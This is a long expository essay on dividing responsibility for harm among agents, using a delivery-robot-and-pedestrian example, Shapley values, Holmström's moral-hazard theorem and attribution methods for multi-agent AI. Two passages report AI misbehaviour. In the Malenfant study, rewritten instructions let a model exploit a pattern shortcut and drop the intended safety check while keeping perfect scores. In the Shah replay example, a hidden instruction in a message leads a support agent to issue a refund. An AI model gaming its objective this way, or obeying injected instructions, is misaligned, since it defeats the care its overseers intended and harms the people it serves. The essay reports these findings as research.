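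Using the worst case instead of the average sounds more cautious, but here it reverses the answer and favours the fast robot. The lowest value with a slow robot is 0, from the walker who has no use for the shortcut, while the total with a fast robot is 1. Looking only at the worst-off person ignores how much the others stand to lose. Lazzati and Metelli's approach instead compares possible regrets, meaning how far each choice could fall short of the best one. If one unit of the walker's welfare counts as much as one unit of the operator's, driving slowly falls short by at most 1 unit and driving fast by at most 4, so this approach favours the slow robot.

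A third version penalises the agent for making anyone worse off than at the start but gives it no credit for improvements. On a street where the robot already drives fast, this would give it no reason to slow down. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the three versions with agents who take turns playing with a doll. With the average version, the doll ends up close to most of them. With the worst-case version, it ends up where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the third, it stays where it is, because moving it would inconvenience one of them.

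In another version of their experiment with the single factory key, the first agent finished before the second arrived. A small positive α₂ was again enough to make the first agent return the key. With a larger α₂, the first agent also carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent and left the key near the entrance. The agents' combined reward was highest at intermediate values of α₂, because at higher values the first agent did work that the second could have done with no more effort. The experiment shows that the reward changes behaviour as intended, but it doesn't test how well the agent copes with uncertainty about goals, because the first agent's reward used the second agent's actual value function.

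The method also needs a realistic distribution, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not addressed how to get one. They suggest observing people, running simulations or crowdsourcing. Observing people brings back the identification problem, because an observer who saw everybody avoiding a fast robot might conclude that nobody cared much about the shortcut. The robot would then have little reason to slow down.

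The basic formula also assumes that the agent finishes before anyone else acts. This fits a household robot that cleans while the family is out better than it fits a robot on a street. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the similar example of a robot cook that shares a kitchen with students and should leave them some milk. A separate version covers agents that act at the same time, but it assumes that the others follow fixed policies. If the walker's policy is always to keep to the path, a slow robot saves her only 2 units, and with equal coefficients the operator's 3 units would outweigh them.

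None of this divides responsibility for a harm after it happens. The formula scores the robot's choices by their expected effect on the walker, but it treats her own actions as part of the environment and so gives her no score. Suppose the considerate robot drives slowly, the walker takes the shortcut, and the robot hits her anyway. Her injury would not show that the robot had chosen badly, and the formula does not split the 2 units of risk between them. The operator's distribution would still be useful evidence, because an investigator could check whether it was a reasonable estimate of what people on that street wanted.

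### Asking people what they want

Asking the walker is more direct. Lazzati and Metelli treat a stated preference as another constraint on the feasible set, like an observed choice. If she says she would accept 3 extra percentage points of risk for the shortcut but not 5, *b* lies between 3 and 5. The best single estimate of her loss is then 4, with an error of at most 1.

A question can also cover things she never gets to choose. She can't choose the robot's speed, so her behaviour reveals nothing about a fear she suffers on both routes. But somebody can ask her whether she would rather walk the path beside a fast robot or beside a slow one with, say, 6 points of extra risk. Her answers to a few such questions would show how much extra risk she would accept to avoid the fear.

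This works only if she answers honestly. If the operator must compensate her for whatever she says she has lost, she gains by saying 7 when the truth is 4. Her record of keeping to the path fits any figure below 8, so the operator can't use it to detect exaggeration within that range.

It helps the walker to say that the shortcut meant a lot to her when she claims for losing it, but little when she defends having used it after an accident. The less it was worth to her, the more confident she must have been that the robot was slow. If it was worth 3, she would have crossed only if she put the chance of a fast robot below one in six, which supports her claim that the robot's slow mornings had misled her. If it was worth 9, she might have crossed even if they hadn't. The operator has the opposite incentive in both disputes, and also has a reason to overstate its own gain from speed.

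People can mislead through their actions too. Suppose an operator runs the tests described above and will permanently slow the robot down for a walker whose *b* is above 5. When half the mornings are fast, a walker with a *b* of 4 does better by keeping to the path. If she takes the shortcut instead, she loses 1 unit each morning of the test, but afterwards she is 4 units a morning better off than she would be with a robot that is always fast. Bergerault and colleagues exclude this kind of bluff by assuming that the follower responds to each policy separately.

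Economists have a well-known procedure in which people do best by reporting their true preferences. The walker names the smallest payment for which she would accept a fast robot, and the operator then draws a price at random. If the price is at least her figure, the robot drives fast and she receives the price. Otherwise, it drives slowly and she receives nothing. If her true loss is 4, saying 6 could make her miss a payment of 5 that she would gladly have taken, and saying 2 could make her accept 3, which is less than her loss.

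The procedure works only if a slow robot is a real alternative, so it can't be used to value a loss that has already happened. It also gets complicated when hundreds of people use the same street and the robot can have only one speed. An anonymous survey before the robot arrives would be simpler. No respondent could increase her own compensation by exaggerating, although people who wanted slower robots might all exaggerate a little. The results could supply the distribution that a considerate robot needs, but not how much the shortcut was worth to the walker who was later hurt.

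## Why dividing exactly the whole harm can weaken the incentive to take care

A walker who knows how an investigator will use her answers may slant them. If she and the operator know beforehand how blame will be divided, they may also change how careful they are. Economists have studied this effect for decades, mostly with pay instead of blame. Their best-known result implies that any rule that divides exactly the whole harm, as the Shapley value does, can weaken the incentive to take care.

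### Holmström's theorem

Suppose two partners each choose how much effort to make, e₁ and e₂, and neither can see the other's choice. Their output is e₁ + e₂, and an effort of e places a burden of e²/2 on the person who makes it. The surplus, which is output minus both burdens, is largest when each makes an effort of 1, because beyond that point extra effort adds more burden than output. Output is then 2, each partner's burden is ½, and the surplus is 1.

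If the partners split the output equally, each keeps only half of what extra effort produces and chooses an effort of 0.5. Output is then 1, the efforts cost 0.125 each, and the surplus is 0.75. Unequal shares produce a smaller surplus. If one partner keeps everything, that partner makes an effort of 1, the other makes none, and the surplus is 0.5.

Moral hazard arises when an action is burdensome to the person taking it and other people cannot properly observe it. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that when effort is hidden and the shares must add up to the output, generally no sharing rule brings about the best effort in equilibrium. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* defines a sharing rule as any function of total output whose shares add up to that output, so the theorem also covers targets, bonuses and fines that one partner pays to the other.

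In the example, suppose both partners make an effort of 1, and then one of them cuts back to 0.9. This saves the slacker 0.095 and lowers output from 2 to 1.9. The slacker's share must fall by at least 0.095 to deter this. But output is 1.9 whichever partner slacked, so both shares must fall by that much, or 0.19 in total, while output falls by only 0.1. However the partners divide the remaining 1.9, at least one of them loses 0.05 or less and would gain by slacking.

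Like the efficiency axiom, the balance condition requires the individual amounts to add up exactly to the total. The term "efficiency" can be confusing here because economists also call the best effort "efficient", and the theorem shows that the two kinds of efficiency conflict.

Holmström's solution drops the balance condition. *Holmstrom (1999)*, a set of study notes, gives a version in which each partner gets half the output if it reaches the best level, and otherwise each loses the entire shortfall. At an output of 1.9, each partner would get 0.9, and 0.1 would be left over. A partner who slacks now loses as much as the team does, so both make an effort of 1 and nothing is left over. The threat has to be credible, but once output has come in at 1.9, both partners would rather split the leftover 0.1 than throw it away. Economists use the term "budget breaker" for an outsider who takes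 it instead.

Some teams can manage without a budget breaker. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) considers partners who also have private information. If that information concerns how effort turns into output, the team can achieve the best result by having some members take shares of the output and pay the others bonuses in proportion to those shares. If it concerns what each person gives up by making an effort, the team needs a budget breaker to achieve that result. The street looks more like the second situation, because only the walker knows the value of the shortcut she gives up by taking care.

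### Charging 16 units for a harm of 10

The equivalent of Holmström's penalty in the accident is to charge the robot's operator and the walker their full difference rewards, 8 units each.

Suppose again that the risk falls on a child standing nearby, so both the operator and the walker can owe something. On a common scale, speed is worth 6 units to the operator and the shortcut is worth the same to the walker.

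| Who takes the risk | Total gains minus harm | Shapley charges | Full charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 for the risk-taker | 2 for the risk-taker |
| Both | 12 − 10 = 2 | 5 each | 8 each |

Under the Shapley charges, each participant gains 4 units by taking the risk if the other is careful and 1 unit if not. Both therefore take it, although their combined gain after subtracting the harm would be twice as high if only one did. Under the full charges, a participant who joins in when the other is already taking the risk gains 6 units but faces a charge of 8. If neither randomises, exactly one of them takes the risk in equilibrium, and the charge equals the harm of 2 units. The extra 6 units are collected only if both take the risk, for instance because each wrongly expects the other to be careful.

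The child's family is owed 10 units, so someone else has to receive the rest of the payments. Returning the rest to the operator and the walker would undo the deterrent. A public road-safety fund is an obvious candidate, but whoever runs it should not also design the crossings, because the fund would collect more when accidents were worse.

The arrangement is harder to enforce in the original accident, where the walker herself is hurt. She already bears the 10 units, so leaving her with a loss of 8 means giving her 2 of the operator's 8 units and sending the other 6 to the fund. The operator could offer her 5 units not to report the accident. Each would then be 3 units better off than under the official rule, just as Holmström's partners would be better off splitting the output they had promised to discard.

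The more serious objection is that overcharging is unfair. Both parties are charged for the 6 units of harm that arise only from the combination of speed and shortcut, so each can complain of paying for harm that the other has already paid for. This objection seems right if the charges are a debt to the family, because the child's loss is 10 units and the family is not owed 16 for it. It is weaker if the charges are penalties, since a court does not halve each robber's sentence when two people commit a robbery together.

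This suggests setting what the operator pays separately from what the walker receives. A company can study the rule and adjust its robots' speed, which is a good reason to charge it the full 8 units. The walker has probably never heard of the Shapley value, and she has a reason to be careful under any rule because she could be hit. Her compensation can then depend mainly on what she knew and whether she was at fault. Full compensation might still make some people less careful, but money rarely makes up for an injury.

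People's attitudes to risk complicate the calculation. People are normally charged after an injury occurs, so a careful person faces a small chance of a very large bill. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that Holmström's unbalanced contract produces the best level of effort when people are neutral about risk, but not always when they dislike it. For people who dislike risk, he proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one when the outcome is low and achieves the best effort in a wider range of cases than any other contract that balances the budget. Using it after an accident would be very unfair, since the person who escapes punishment may have been no more careful than the rest.

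One person's payment may also depend on somebody else's performance for reasons unrelated to joint harm. Holmström (1981), in the working-paper version of *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argues that comparing workers helps only by providing information about what each of them did. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, finds a different reason, which applies when an employer does not know everything the workers could do. In one example, working always succeeds and costs the worker 0.25, and each success earns the employer 1. Paying 0.5 for each success guarantees the employer at least 0.25 per worker. Paying each worker 0.5 only when both succeed raises that guarantee to 0.375, although neither worker can affect the other's task. The gain comes from paying less when workers slack, so it helps the employer's budget but would not help a pedestrian.

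Holmström's theorem leaves one way to keep the total charge at 10, which is to observe what each participant did. His proof depends on effort being hidden, and a recording would reveal it to an investigator. The city could then give the walker priority, charging her the 2 units of harm that her shortcut would have caused with a slow robot and charging the operator the other 8. With gains of 6 each, she would cross and the operator would slow down, for a net gain of 4, the best available. But giving someone the right of way, as traffic law does, breaks the Shapley axiom of symmetry, which requires equal charges here because the robot and the walker add the same amounts of harm to every coalition.

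### When doing better brings more blame

Even when nothing is hidden, dividing the whole shortfall equally between symmetric agents can reward bad conduct. In a 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues introduce performance monotonicity, which requires that an agent not receive more blame for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the team, if all the other agents keep their policies.

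No method can have this property together with efficiency, symmetry and invariance. Invariance means that an agent gets no blame if it could not have improved the result, either alone or by joining any group of others. The proof that these properties are incompatible uses two agents who each choose action 0, 1 or 2 and receive a team reward.

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
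|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose agent 2 chooses 0.

1. If agent 1 also chooses 0, the reward is 0, which is 2 short of the best. Either agent could have made up the difference alone by choosing 2. Symmetry and efficiency therefore give each of them a blame of 1.
2. If agent 1 chooses 1 instead, the reward is 0.9, which is 1.1 short. Agent 2 can no longer change the result, so invariance gives it no blame. Efficiency then gives all 1.1 to agent 1.

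Agent 1 has raised the team's reward from 0 to 0.9, but its blame has gone up from 1 to 1.1. If every 0.9 in the table is replaced with 0.1, Agent 1 raises the reward by only 0.1, and its blame nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.9.

The rule creates a perverse incentive, because an agent that wants to avoid blame does better by leaving the team with nothing. One could still defend this result by arguing that agent 1, by choosing 1, stopped its partner from rescuing the situation and perhaps should answer for that.

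Triantafyllou and colleagues also found the problem in their grid experiment. One agent could override its partner's moves, and they trained it using models of the partner that ranged from accurate to wrong. Its policy was best for the team when the model was accurate, so a method with performance monotonicity should give it the least blame in that case. The Shapley value did not, so the agent could have reduced its blame by misjudging its partner.

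Scoring each agent by how much it alone could have improved the result satisfies performance monotonicity, but the total blame can be far too high or too low. In one version of the experiment with four agents on a graph, any single agent could have fixed the result by changing its behaviour, so each was blamed for the whole shortfall and the total was four times too large. In another version, at least two agents had to change, so none could have fixed the result alone and none was blamed.

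Their own proposal, average participation, is a compromise. It considers every possible group of agents and works out how much the group could have improved the result if everyone else had acted as before. It divides that amount equally among the group's "pivotal" members, those whose Shapley value is above zero, and then averages over all the groups:

βᵢ = 1/(2ⁿ − 1) × Σ Δ_S / k_S

The sum runs over every group S that contains agent i, Δ_S is the improvement the group could have made, and k_S is its number of pivotal members. An agent that is not pivotal gets zero. In the accident, the robot alone could have reduced the harm by 8 units, the walker alone by 8, and the two together by 10. Each therefore receives (8 + 5)/3, or about 4.33 units, leaving 1.33 of the 10 units unassigned.

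This method never assigns more than the total, and in the grid experiment it gave the overriding agent the least blame for its best policy. It gives up a good deal in return:

- **The whole total.** The scores add up only to the average improvement over all groups. If four agents all had to change their behaviour to fix a problem, only one of the 15 possible groups could have done it, and the method assigns a fifteenth of the shortfall.
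- **Full performance monotonicity.** The guarantee covers only changes that leave the same agents pivotal. In the version of the proof with 0.1 in the table, agent 2 stops being pivotal, and agent 1's blame still rises from 1 to about 1.27 when it improves the result.
- **Independence from uninvolved people.** If the man on the bench joins the list, his own score is zero, but he adds groups that could have done little or nothing. The robot's score falls from 4.33 to 3.71 units. An operator would have an interest in listing everyone on the street.

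Performance monotonicity also may not deter bad conduct when people have their own goals. It ensures that better conduct never brings more blame, but not that the blame for bad conduct outweighs the profit. If average participation set the operator's charge for speeding past a walker on the shortcut, the charge would be 4.33 units, and an operator that gained 6 by speeding would still speed. Multiplying every score by about 1.85 would raise the charge to 8, but the two charges would again total 16.

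### Language models that can pay to protect another agent

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests how AI agents respond to this kind of incentive by turning Holmström's model into a text game. Each of two agents must pick from a list of options with published values. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent can either answer a question of its own, worth up to 0.35, or give up 0.10 to make a query that reveals its partner's unsafe option, and then post a warning. An agent earns 0.15 for picking the best safe option, and each earns another 0.50 if both do so.

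A query therefore costs 0.45 in all, and the warning helps somebody else. If correct choices depend on warnings, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner queries | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent queries** | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| **Agent does not** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do better if they both query than if neither does, and both outcomes are equilibria. But querying is an agent's better choice only if it is more than 90 per cent sure its partner will query too.

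In one experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner to do its part every time and varied the cost of a query and the model's share of the team reward. Querying helped the pair in every case, but the model itself gained only if its share was above 0.35 plus the cost of the query. Three models switched between querying and not querying close to this boundary. The table shows how far their switching points were from it on average, and how often they queried when doing so would lose them 0.05, make no difference or gain them 0.05.

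| Model | Mean error | Loses 0.05 | No difference | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where querying had the lower payoff. Opus did so in 46.3 per cent, even though it rarely queried just below the boundary. Both models identified the option with the higher payoff every time Malenfant checked, so these were not arithmetic mistakes. Their explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritised keeping the partner away from the unsafe option.

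This generosity did not carry over to the full game, where the partner was unscripted. Fable queried in 55.6 per cent of cases when a query was free and in 5.6 per cent when it cost 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any query cost. Sol, which had closely followed its private payoff, still queried in 98.9 per cent of cases at a cost of 0.15, and in 4.4 per cent at 0.40. A model's willingness to protect others in one setting is therefore poor evidence of what it will do in another.

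Malenfant also used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions based on its scores. It raised the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while queries fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent of opportunities. The rewritten instructions relied on a shortcut. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest published value, so Muse Spark could pick the next highest without checking anything. With the rewritten instructions, success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With the original instructions, the model succeeded in 89.1 and 100 per cent of these games, respectively.

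Rewarding the joint result had produced perfect results but removed the care that the game was meant to encourage. The same could happen on a street where walkers always keep to the path. A robot rewarded only for avoiding injuries could stop checking the lane and still keep a perfect record until somebody stepped into it.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, gives credit for the query itself. It creates four versions of each game that look identical but have different unsafe options, then replays each version with and without the query. A query earns credit only if it improves the result in all four versions. With CREDIT, Muse Spark queried every time and succeeded in every test, including those that broke or reversed the pattern. This is good evidence that individual credit can restore care that a team reward had eliminated, but the method requires an experimenter who can change the hidden facts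 and run everyone again.

The experiments show that some language models respond very precisely to a charge when the prompt spells it out. An operator that uses such a model and tells it the charge for each accident should expect less care if the charge is too low. The experiments can't show how a pedestrian would respond. Nobody gives her a list of payoffs or checks that she understands it, and she may act from habit, fear or hurry. She also risks injury, while the models risked only points. Even the models that protected their partners were playing for a shared team reward, which the pedestrian and the operator don't have.

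### Agents that count responsibility as a cost

A designer can also make an agent care about its share of responsibility directly. Mu and Najib, whose method divided responsibility between two cars at a snowy junction, give each agent the utility

uᵢ = expected reward − λ × Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is the agent's Shapley responsibility for a bad outcome and λ sets how much it matters. The agents then look for an equilibrium in which none can do better by changing its own balance between reward and responsibility. Mu and Najib prove that for outcomes such as reaching or avoiding a crash, a computer can find such an equilibrium with a manageable amount of memory, though not necessarily quickly.

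In the paper's worked example, λ is 10, and in equilibrium one car brakes with probability 0.42 and the other with probability 0.625. The formulas assign the first car zero responsibility regardless of what it does, which conflicts with the 0.64 it receives elsewhere in the paper when neither car brakes. The example therefore illustrates the procedure better than it shows how much assigning responsibility would change behaviour.

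In the street example, let *b* again be the share of walkers who take the shortcut, and suppose that they do not react to the robot's speed. A fast robot adds 2 + 6*b* units of expected harm, but its expected responsibility is only 2 + 3*b* units, because the Shapley value assigns the walkers half of the harm that arises from combining speeding with the shortcut. With the original gain of 3 and a λ of 1, the operator speeds whenever *b* is below one third, but the added harm exceeds the gain once *b* is above one sixth. If a quarter of walkers take the shortcut, the operator's expected responsibility is 2.75 units, so the operator speeds, adding 3.5 units of harm for a gain of 3.

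An operator that counts only its share of the harm takes too little care, which is Holmström's problem again. When everybody takes the shortcut, raising λ to 1.6 corrects this, because the operator's share of 5 is then counted as the full harm of 8. But when everybody keeps to the path, the same λ makes the operator count a harm of 2 as 3.2, so it gives up a gain of 3 to avoid a harm of 2. The right λ depends on how many walkers take the shortcut, so the designer would have to estimate that number and revise the estimate as people adapted to the robot.

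Mu and Najib's calculation also requires every agent's rewards and its λ, which is how much the agent minds being blamed. A designer can choose λ for a robot but not for a walker, who may not think about blame at all when she steps into the lane.

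## Why bystanders cannot be included in central training

A designer can neither set the walker's attitude to blame nor put her through training. COMA and related methods get most of the numbers used to calculate their scores from a central training phase. Because the walker takes no part in that phase, someone has to find those numbers elsewhere or guess them.

### What central training supplies

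Amato points out that when there is no central training phase, for instance because nobody has a simulator, agents must learn separately while they are already operating.

Central training gives COMA's critic varied examples of behavior, as well as the full state and everyone's actions. A learning agent soon settles into whatever has worked, and the critic then sees few examples of anything else. Foerster and colleagues prevented this by giving every action a minimum probability, ε divided by the number of possible actions. They lowered ε steadily from 0.5 to 0.02 over 750 games, so early in training the agents often tried combinations that no sensible player would choose. Even so, the difficulty of exploring together, rather than the central critic, limited the team's size.

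Suppose the robot and the walker trained under the same rule. Each has two actions, so at first each would take each one at least a quarter of the time, and every row of the harm table would come up in at least one run in 16. Over 750 runs, the rule alone would put the walker on the shortcut in front of a fast robot about 16 times. At a 10 per cent risk, the walker would be injured once or twice to produce a rough estimate of one entry in the table.

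Simulated injuries harm nobody, but on a real street a researcher cannot undo a collision and repeat it with a slower robot. Pedestrians also don't take instructions about which route to explore, and they would be right to refuse one that sent them in front of a fast robot. A researcher who arranged such an encounter without telling them would be injuring people to collect data.

### The missing half of the table

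Suppose the operator has a year of real data, in which the robot made every delivery at full speed and a camera recorded which route people took. The log records a harm of 2 for the path and 10 for the shortcut, but nothing for slow driving. The table shows two critics that fit this log equally well.

| Robot | Walker | Harm in the log | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | path | 2 | 2 | 2 |
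| fast | shortcut | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| slow | path | no data | 0 | 0 |
| slow | shortcut | no data | 2 | 9 |

By the first critic's estimate, the robot slowing down would have prevented 8 of the 10 units of harm in the accident, compared with 1 unit by the second's. Switching to the second critic lowers the robot's Shapley share from 5 units to 1.5 and raises the walker's from 5 to 8.5.

The log fits both critics equally well. Training corrects a critic's predictions only for actions that somebody took, so its figure for slow driving comes from how the network happens to extrapolate. Another year of fast deliveries would make the 2 and the 10 more precise but leave the other two rows empty. This gap doesn't show up in COMA's own score, which is zero for a robot that never drives slowly, whichever critic is right.

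Outside knowledge can narrow the range. An engineer can measure how quickly the robot stops at each speed. If a slow robot stops within half a metre, a risk of 9 per cent is hard to believe, which is a good reason to prefer the first critic. But the risk also depends on how carefully people cross in front of a slow robot, which a braking test cannot measure.

### Rerunning a team of language models

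Teams of language models do not have this gap because someone can rerun them. For example, SHARP scores a run with one worker masked out and the other agents' actions preserved. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) makes a change and reruns everything after it.

In Shah's main example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because that step only carried out an earlier decision. The method finds the decision as follows:

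1. Restore the exact situation in which the agent chose a particular step.
2. Have the same model choose that step again.
3. Let the run continue from there to a new outcome.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare how often the outcome is bad with what happened originally.

Choosing an early step again also gives every later step another chance to go differently, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, after which the agent is committed to the bad outcome.

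When two steps cause a failure together, Shah uses the Shapley value. He tested it on an artificial run whose causes he had planted himself. The run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the figures imply that each does so 30 per cent of the time when chosen again. Choosing both again therefore lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09. Splitting that 0.91 reduction equally gives each step 0.455. The method's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for a third step that made no difference. This is convincing evidence that the arithmetic works, but nobody can check it this way on a street accident, where the true shares are in dispute.

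The method has limits even for software. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, such as one that sends money, and uses imitation tools in the demonstrations. The method also cannot measure the effect of an agent that always does the same thing, because it chooses the agent's action again from the same policy. A robot that always drives fast would choose fast every time, so the harm would stay at 10. Someone would have to force it to drive slowly and then know what happened next.

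*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) shows how a replay that leaves out one of the causes can attribute a loss wrongly. The study covers software agents that handle payments and sometimes lose money because messages between financial systems arrive late or never. In one case, a payment had gone through, but the confirmation never reached the agent and another message arrived out of order, which left the merchant $28 worse off. Repairing either message would have prevented the loss, and the Shapley value assigns $14 to each. A method that could vary only the agent's actions attributed all $28 to the agent's failure to ship the goods at the start. Across the 365 test cases in which faulty messages caused the loss, that method attributed the entire $114,383.40 to the agent.

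A replay of the street accident that varied only the robot's choices could likewise attribute the harm only to the robot. Sharma could add the missing causes because the test environment generated its faults from a recorded random seed, so an episode could run again with one message restored and everything else the same. The full Shapley division took about 280 reruns per case, whereas nobody can rerun the street accident even once with only the walker's decision changed.

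Reruns do not always give a coalition a clear value either. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the same agents can produce different results depending on the order in which they act and who reads whose messages. Removing one agent also changes what later agents read, so they may write something different. The paper instead traces which information the answer depended on in a single finished run. In one example, agent B supplies the key evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer from B's original. B and E each receive half the credit, and C receives none because the answer did not need the rewrite.

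These scores match the Shapley value if a group's result depends only on who is in it, everything relevant is observable, and order makes no difference. In a 50-case test on a medical question-answering team built to meet these conditions, the scores ranked the agents with a correlation of 0.814 to the exact Shapley ranking, compared with 0.575 for removing one agent at a time. A street accident breaks at least two of the conditions. It matters whether the walker was already in the lane when the robot arrived or stepped out in front of it, and most of what influenced her was not recorded.

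People can also disagree about a failure when the log is complete. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, three experts read the full logs of 289 runs and independently marked the steps they thought had caused each failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement may be due to oversight, since the longer type of run averaged 33 steps. But it fits the paper's claim that a failure can have several reasonable explanations.

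Attribution is therefore hard even for investigators who can read every message and rerun every step. In an accident with a bystander, they face the same disagreements about what people should have done, and they can no longer find out what would have happened otherwise.

### Simulated pedestrians

Researchers can use a simulated pedestrian instead of a real one, and can reset and endanger it as often as they like. The results are useful only if the simulated pedestrian behaves as real people would in situations that the data do not cover.

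*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) addresses the shortage of dangerous encounters in real recordings. Its simulated vehicles and pedestrians learned from real near-collisions, then produced more than 198,000 new encounters, which statistically matched the real ones in severity and in how people responded. These encounters should be very useful for testing a vehicle's brakes, but their match with past encounters does not show how people would respond to a vehicle that behaves differently from those in the recordings.

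A simulator built from the year of fast deliveries would mostly contain people who had learned to keep to the path. If the operator put a slow robot into it, they would stay on the path and the predicted harm would be 0. Real walkers would notice the change and take the shortcut, and the harm would be 2. Economists call this the Lucas critique. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that responses estimated from past data stop holding once people notice that policy has changed and revise their expectations. Very small changes, such as slowing the robot by 1 per cent, may be an exception because people could take a long time to notice them, but the change from fast to slow would be too large to qualify.

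In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained one model on pedestrians' close encounters with human-driven cars in six American cities and another on encounters with a self-driving test car. The second model reproduced pedestrians' forward speeds around the test car with a typical error of 0.28 metres per second. When the researchers used the first model to simulate pedestrians around the test car, the simulated pedestrians averaged 2.17 metres per second, about twice the real average of 1.08. Some of the error may come from differences in how the vehicles moved, but an investigator who relied on the first model would still be misled.

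*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It specifies limits on how a pedestrian can perceive, think and move, and uses a learning algorithm to find good behaviour within those limits. The simulated pedestrian can therefore respond to a new kind of vehicle with new behaviour rather than repeating the old. The model reproduces many findings about real pedestrians, including which gaps in traffic they accept, when they hesitate and how they change speed to avoid a car. Somebody still has to decide how much the simulated pedestrian values her time compared with her safety, which is the same quantity that was hard to infer from the walker's choices.

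Anyone who uses such a simulation must also say which change it represents. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) argues that simulations used to guide policy need an explicit causal meaning, because plausible behaviour is not enough. In the street example, this includes saying whether the simulated pedestrians have heard that the robot is now slow.

### Language models in place of people

Researchers also ask language models to play the part of people, which is quick and cheap and often gives good results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replication work in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, reproduced between 73 and 81 per cent of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments. It reproduced only 46 to 63 per cent of interaction effects, where the influence of one factor depends on another. The accident depends on an interaction, since 6 of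 its 10 units arise only when speed and the shortcut occur together.

A simulation may also get the direction of an effect right but not its strength, according to earlier research summarised in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026). Dividing a harm requires an accurate estimate of strength too. Both critics in the table correctly predict that a slow robot is safer, but one estimates that the robot's speed added 8 units of harm and the other estimates 1.

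*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent comparison, in which 451 people and 31 language models played customers bringing the same 165 customer service requests, such as booking a flight, to the same AI agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to real users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The agent succeeded with 63.6 per cent of the human customers and with as many as 77.8 per cent of the simulated ones.

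Simulated customers made things easier by giving all the details at once and rarely complaining. Almost half of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's. Telling another model about these differences brought some of its habits closer to people's but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. Newer models may do better, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models outside OpenAI's GPT series were not reliably better at imitating people. If simulated pedestrians were similarly obliging, they would step aside for a robot when real people would not, and the robot would look safer than it was.

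The errors also vary with who is being imitated. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customers, and the simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An operator that tested its robot with simulated people might misjudge some neighbourhoods more than others.

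Attitudes to risk matter most on a street. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people are less averse to losses than real ones. Suppose the robot is fast on one morning in five, and the walker knows this. A shortcut gains the walker 4 units but adds 3.2 units of average harm. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally would take it, but someone who counts each unit of harm one and a half times would weigh the added harm as 4.8 and keep to the path. If the simulated walker were the first kind and the real walker the second, the simulation would predict an average harm of 3.6 units a morning when the real figure was 0.4.

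An investigator also needs to know what this particular walker would have done, not just what walkers do on average. "Digital twins" are language models given detailed information about one real person. One study reported that twins based on two-hour interviews matched people's answers to a social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tested twins on a much wider range of questions, found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and the people's. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that a simulation can match the summary figures for a population without matching the individuals in it. Twins that correctly predicted that 20 per cent of walkers take the shortcut could still be wrong about which ones.

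### Estimates from the robot's own experience

A robot might learn the effect of its speed from its own deliveries instead of from simulated people. In 2015, Colby and Curran proposed something similar for teams whose scoring formula is unknown. Each agent estimates how the team's score depends on what that agent can observe, then uses the estimate to work out what the score would have been had it acted differently. In two test problems, these agents learned faster and performed better than agents trained on the team's score.

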